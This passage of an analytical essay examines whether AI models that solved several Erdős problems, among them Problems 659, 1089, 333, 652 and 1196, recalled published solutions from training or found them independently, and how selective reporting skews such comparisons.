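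This is a rare case in which models from two companies took the same route to an "open" problem and neither could have copied the other's answer. Both could have learned it from the forum, which Mahdavi and colleagues, among others, have turned into training data. The formulas involve some free choices, so a match on all six indices is better evidence of a common source than a match only on the idea of cancelling neighbouring coefficients. But the identity may be one of the first that a competent search finds. Comparing it with the identities contestants found in 2012 would help to settle this.

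The researchers scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs for all three rediscovered problems and concluded that it had not taken its solutions directly from the published ones. The logs can show what Aletheia looked up during the run, but they might not reveal a solution learned in training, because the model could use it without opening a page or naming a source.

#### Problem 659

Problem 659 is to find $n$ points in the plane that determine at most a constant times $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ distinct distances, with every four of the points determining at least three. A square grid has few enough distances, but it contains squares, whose four corners determine only two (the side and the diagonal).

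Aletheia used a slanted grid instead, in which every squared distance has the form $m^2 + mk + 2k^2$ for whole numbers $m$ and $k$. A classical theorem shows that few enough integers have this form. Four points with only two distances must form a square, contain an equilateral triangle, or form a particular trapezoid. The trapezoid has two squared distances with an irrational ratio, which is impossible when all squared distances are integers. A short argument with complex numbers rules out squares and equilateral triangles.

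While checking the literature, the researchers found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer. They searched the logs and verified that Aletheia had not accessed the post during the run. The post also doesn't cover the trapezoid, so Aletheia must have found at least that step elsewhere or worked it out.

The choice of grid might be better evidence of recall than the logs are. A rectangular grid with sides 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ would also work, by the same argument, and so would many others. If several models kept choosing one published grid when many would work, the problem itself would explain that less well than it would explain a shared decision to replace the square grid. A user also obtained a full solution from Gemini 3.0, but Aletheia runs on Gemini too, so a match between those two would be weak evidence of agreement between developers.

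#### Problem 1089

Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number such that any $g_d(n)$ points in $d$-dimensional space determine at least $n$ different distances. Problem 1089 asks, among other things, whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ approaches a limit as $d$ grows. Aletheia showed that for $n \ge 2$ it approaches $1/(n-1)!$, by trapping $g_d(n)$ between two bounds:

$$\binom{d+1}{n-1} + 1 \;\le\; g_d(n) \;\le\; \binom{d+n-1}{n-1} + 1.$$

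The lower bound comes from a simple set of points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The upper bound is a theorem that Bannai, Bannai and Stanton published in 1983. For $n = 3$, the bounds are 56 and 67 when $d = 10$, and both bounds divided by $d^2$ approach $\frac{1}{2}$ as $d$ grows.

Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log has no record of it accessing that paper, but the 1983 sequel appears there many times. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing what it learned in training without attribution.

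That suspicion seems reasonable, but the model could also have reached the answer without having seen the 1981 remark. A solver who knows the 1983 theorem already has the harder half of the proof, and the points for the other half come from a standard construction. The log shows that the model knew the surrounding literature well, but not whether it remembered the solution or derived it from the theorem and the construction.

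#### Problem 333

Problem 333 is whether every set $A$ of whole numbers with density zero can be covered by the sums of pairs from a very sparse set $B$, one with far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ members up to $N$. The answer is no, which follows from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, before Erdős posed the question. Aletheia's solution retraced their argument and cited it only in the last line.

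The theorem is that for most sets $A$ of $n$ numbers up to $N$, any $B$ that covers $A$ has at least the smaller of $n/\log N$ and $\sqrt{N}/2$ members. A short count proves this. If $B$ has $m \le \sqrt{N}/2$ members, it has at most $m^2 \le N/4$ sums, so it covers at most a fraction $4^{-n}$ of the possible sets $A$. There are at most $N^m$ choices of $B$, so together they cover at most a fraction $N^m 4^{-n}$, which is tiny if $m \le n/\log N$ and $n$ is large. Many mathematicians would try a count like this first, so without the citation, a match with the 1977 paper would have been weak evidence of recall.

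Barreto and his friend Liam Price worked on the same problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto announced on Christmas morning in 2025 what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out the 1977 paper.

### Clues in a misremembered theorem

Problem 652, which has no known earlier solution, allows another comparison between companies. It concerns $n$ points in the plane, ranked from lowest to highest by the number of different distances from each point to the others. The question is, roughly, whether the $k$th lowest count must be an ever larger multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ as $k$ grows.

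Aletheia drew circles around the $k$ lowest-ranked points so that every other point lay on $k$ circles, one around each centre. A theorem of Pach and Sharir limits how often points and curves can meet, so if the counts were too low, there would be too few circles for the points to lie on them this often. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved the problem by applying a published theorem, a more recent one by Mathialagan. A coder who treats the theorem as the decisive idea would record two routes, while one who treats the reduction to a known theorem as decisive might record only one.

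Aletheia also got the Pach–Sharir theorem slightly wrong. The main term of the bound for $m$ points and $n$ circles is $m^{3/5} n^{4/5}$, but Aletheia used $m^{2/3} n^{2/3}$, which is the term for straight lines. It also cited a numbered theorem that the researchers could not find. A model copying from an open page would be unlikely to make these mistakes, so Aletheia probably recalled the theorem from training and confused it with the better-known case of lines. Such errors can be evidence of recall that doesn't appear in the log, although here the model recalled a theorem to use in a proof, not a solution to the problem.

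Another internal Google model solved a stronger version of Problem 75 with essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper. The researchers had the full logs but found them difficult to audit, and could not establish whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it.

### A 60-year-old problem and an unusual route

In April 2026, Price gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. As Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* recounts, he had no advanced training in mathematics, didn't know the problem's history and used a single prompt. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had conjectured in the 1960s that if every number in a primitive set $A$ is at least $x$, then

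$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a} \le 1 + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that vanishes as $x$ grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399 in place of 1.

The proof depends on chains of numbers in which each number divides the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from such a chain, so if a random chain passes through each number $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the probabilities for the members of a primitive set add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a random chain for which $p(a)$ is close to $1/(a \log a)$ when $a$ is large. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues have since reworked and extended the proof in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

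Much of the earlier work had implicitly used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's chain divides $n$ by a prime power $q$ chosen with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$. $\Lambda$ is the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory that equals $\log p$ when $q$ is a power of the prime $p$. From 12, the chain goes to 4 with probability 0.44, and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each. The $p(a)$ for this chain has the required size.

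Terence Tao, a co-author of the later paper, told Scientific American that earlier researchers had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Accounts of that wrong turn differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, whereas GPT kept to its original language. A contributor to the problem's discussion page, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, first blamed a move to a continuous setting. After someone objected that the main earlier arguments were discrete, the contributor suggested instead that those arguments had tracked only a number's size and largest prime factor, while the new proof used all its prime factors. Alexeev and colleagues' description in terms of two chains is the most precise, and under it the new route looks closely related to the old one.

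Nobody seems to have found an earlier solution that the model could have recalled. But the general technique dates back to at least 1966, when David Lubell used random chains to prove a classic theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. Applying that technique to whole numbers could be called reasoning or recall at a more general level, and Barrie and Törnberg disagreed with their critics over the same question.

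#### Ten more runs

The research group Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. According to a contributor to Bloom's page, who read the results quickly, eight runs ended with a claimed proof and the other two with an assessment that the conjecture was plausible. Almost all used a random chain, and many mentioned Lubell, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt process.

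The runs agreed almost completely on the general technique, but their particular chains differed from the original. That difference is partly one of presentation. Two runs built their chains from random clocks attached to a number's prime factors, and later analysis showed that these chains step downwards with the same von Mangoldt probabilities as the original chain.

The original proof was already public when contributors discussed these runs, and asking a model not to search is a weaker safeguard than blocking search. But a run that had copied the public proof would probably have used the von Mangoldt process, so copying seems unlikely. The ten runs are therefore some of the best evidence that models can converge on one route without a canonical solution to the problem itself, because a familiar technique from a neighbouring field can be enough.

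All the runs used one model, and no one appears to have published comparable runs with other companies' models, so it is unclear whether Gemini or Claude would also use random chains. Testing this would now require models trained before April 2026, with search blocked.

#### Where the idea came from

OpenAI shows users only a summary of GPT-5.4 Pro's reasoning. In the summary of Price's run, the model took up random chains early, dropped them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to chains. The von Mangoldt function never appears in the summary, so readers can't tell from it where the decisive idea came from. Users then asked the model to audit its own reasoning, but the audit didn't reveal the idea's origin either. Any explanation a model writes afterwards is also new text, and may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of its reasoning.

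In a more informative experiment on the same page, a user trying to reverse-engineer the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model, wrote down what the chain's probabilities had to satisfy. The model strongly favoured making the weights of a number's divisors add up to its logarithm, because otherwise there was no reason to expect the sums to simplify. The von Mangoldt function has this property. Once a solver has decided to use a random chain, the requirements of the proof may therefore lead to this one, and two models could agree on it without a shared source for the final step.

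### Which cases become known

The cases above are a very selective sample. One contributor to the discussion of Problem 1196 pointed out that people have run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and report almost only the successes. The contributor asked anyone repeating the experiment to announce it in advance and commit to reporting failures. Feng and colleagues' project is valuable partly because it reports how many problems were tried, with 13 meaningful solutions from 700. Quanta Magazine reports that a second DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 open problems in May 2026.

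Publicity also biases which cases become known, because surprising routes make news and routine ones attract attention mainly when someone has mistakenly announced them as new. Some of the people who describe the surprising routes also have a stake in them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* notes that Barreto, who praised the random-chain idea as a creative step that humans had overlooked, said he would soon join OpenAI.

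Selection also affects how to read the number of rediscoveries. Suppose that 100 of the 700 problems had forgotten solutions and 600 were truly open. Aletheia would then have solved 3% of the first group and 0.8% of the second, not counting the five solutions it took from the literature. The model could produce such a gap by remembering some of the forgotten solutions, but the gap could also arise without any memory of them if the already solved problems were easier. With only eight solutions in total, it could also be partly chance.

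Feng and colleagues favour the second explanation for much of what they saw. They think AI solutions to these problems are so often redundant because they are too simple to have attracted attention if a human had found them. They also think it highly plausible that people had already found the five apparently new solutions and never published them. Problems that simple may have only one natural solution, so a model whose solution matches an old paper did not necessarily recall it.

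Mathematicians also have more reason to search for earlier solutions when a model has solved a problem than when it has failed. They may recognise an old proof more easily if it resembles the new one, and overlook a solution that is a special case of a more general theorem. Both tendencies would make AI solutions look closer to the literature than they are on average.

A fairer comparison would start with all the problems whose earlier solutions turned up later, including those that models failed to solve. The community wiki where Tao tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems could help identify candidates. Researchers could then compare new solutions by models and by people who had not seen the old one, recording both the general technique and arbitrary choices, such as the grid in Problem 659 or the indices in Problem 397.
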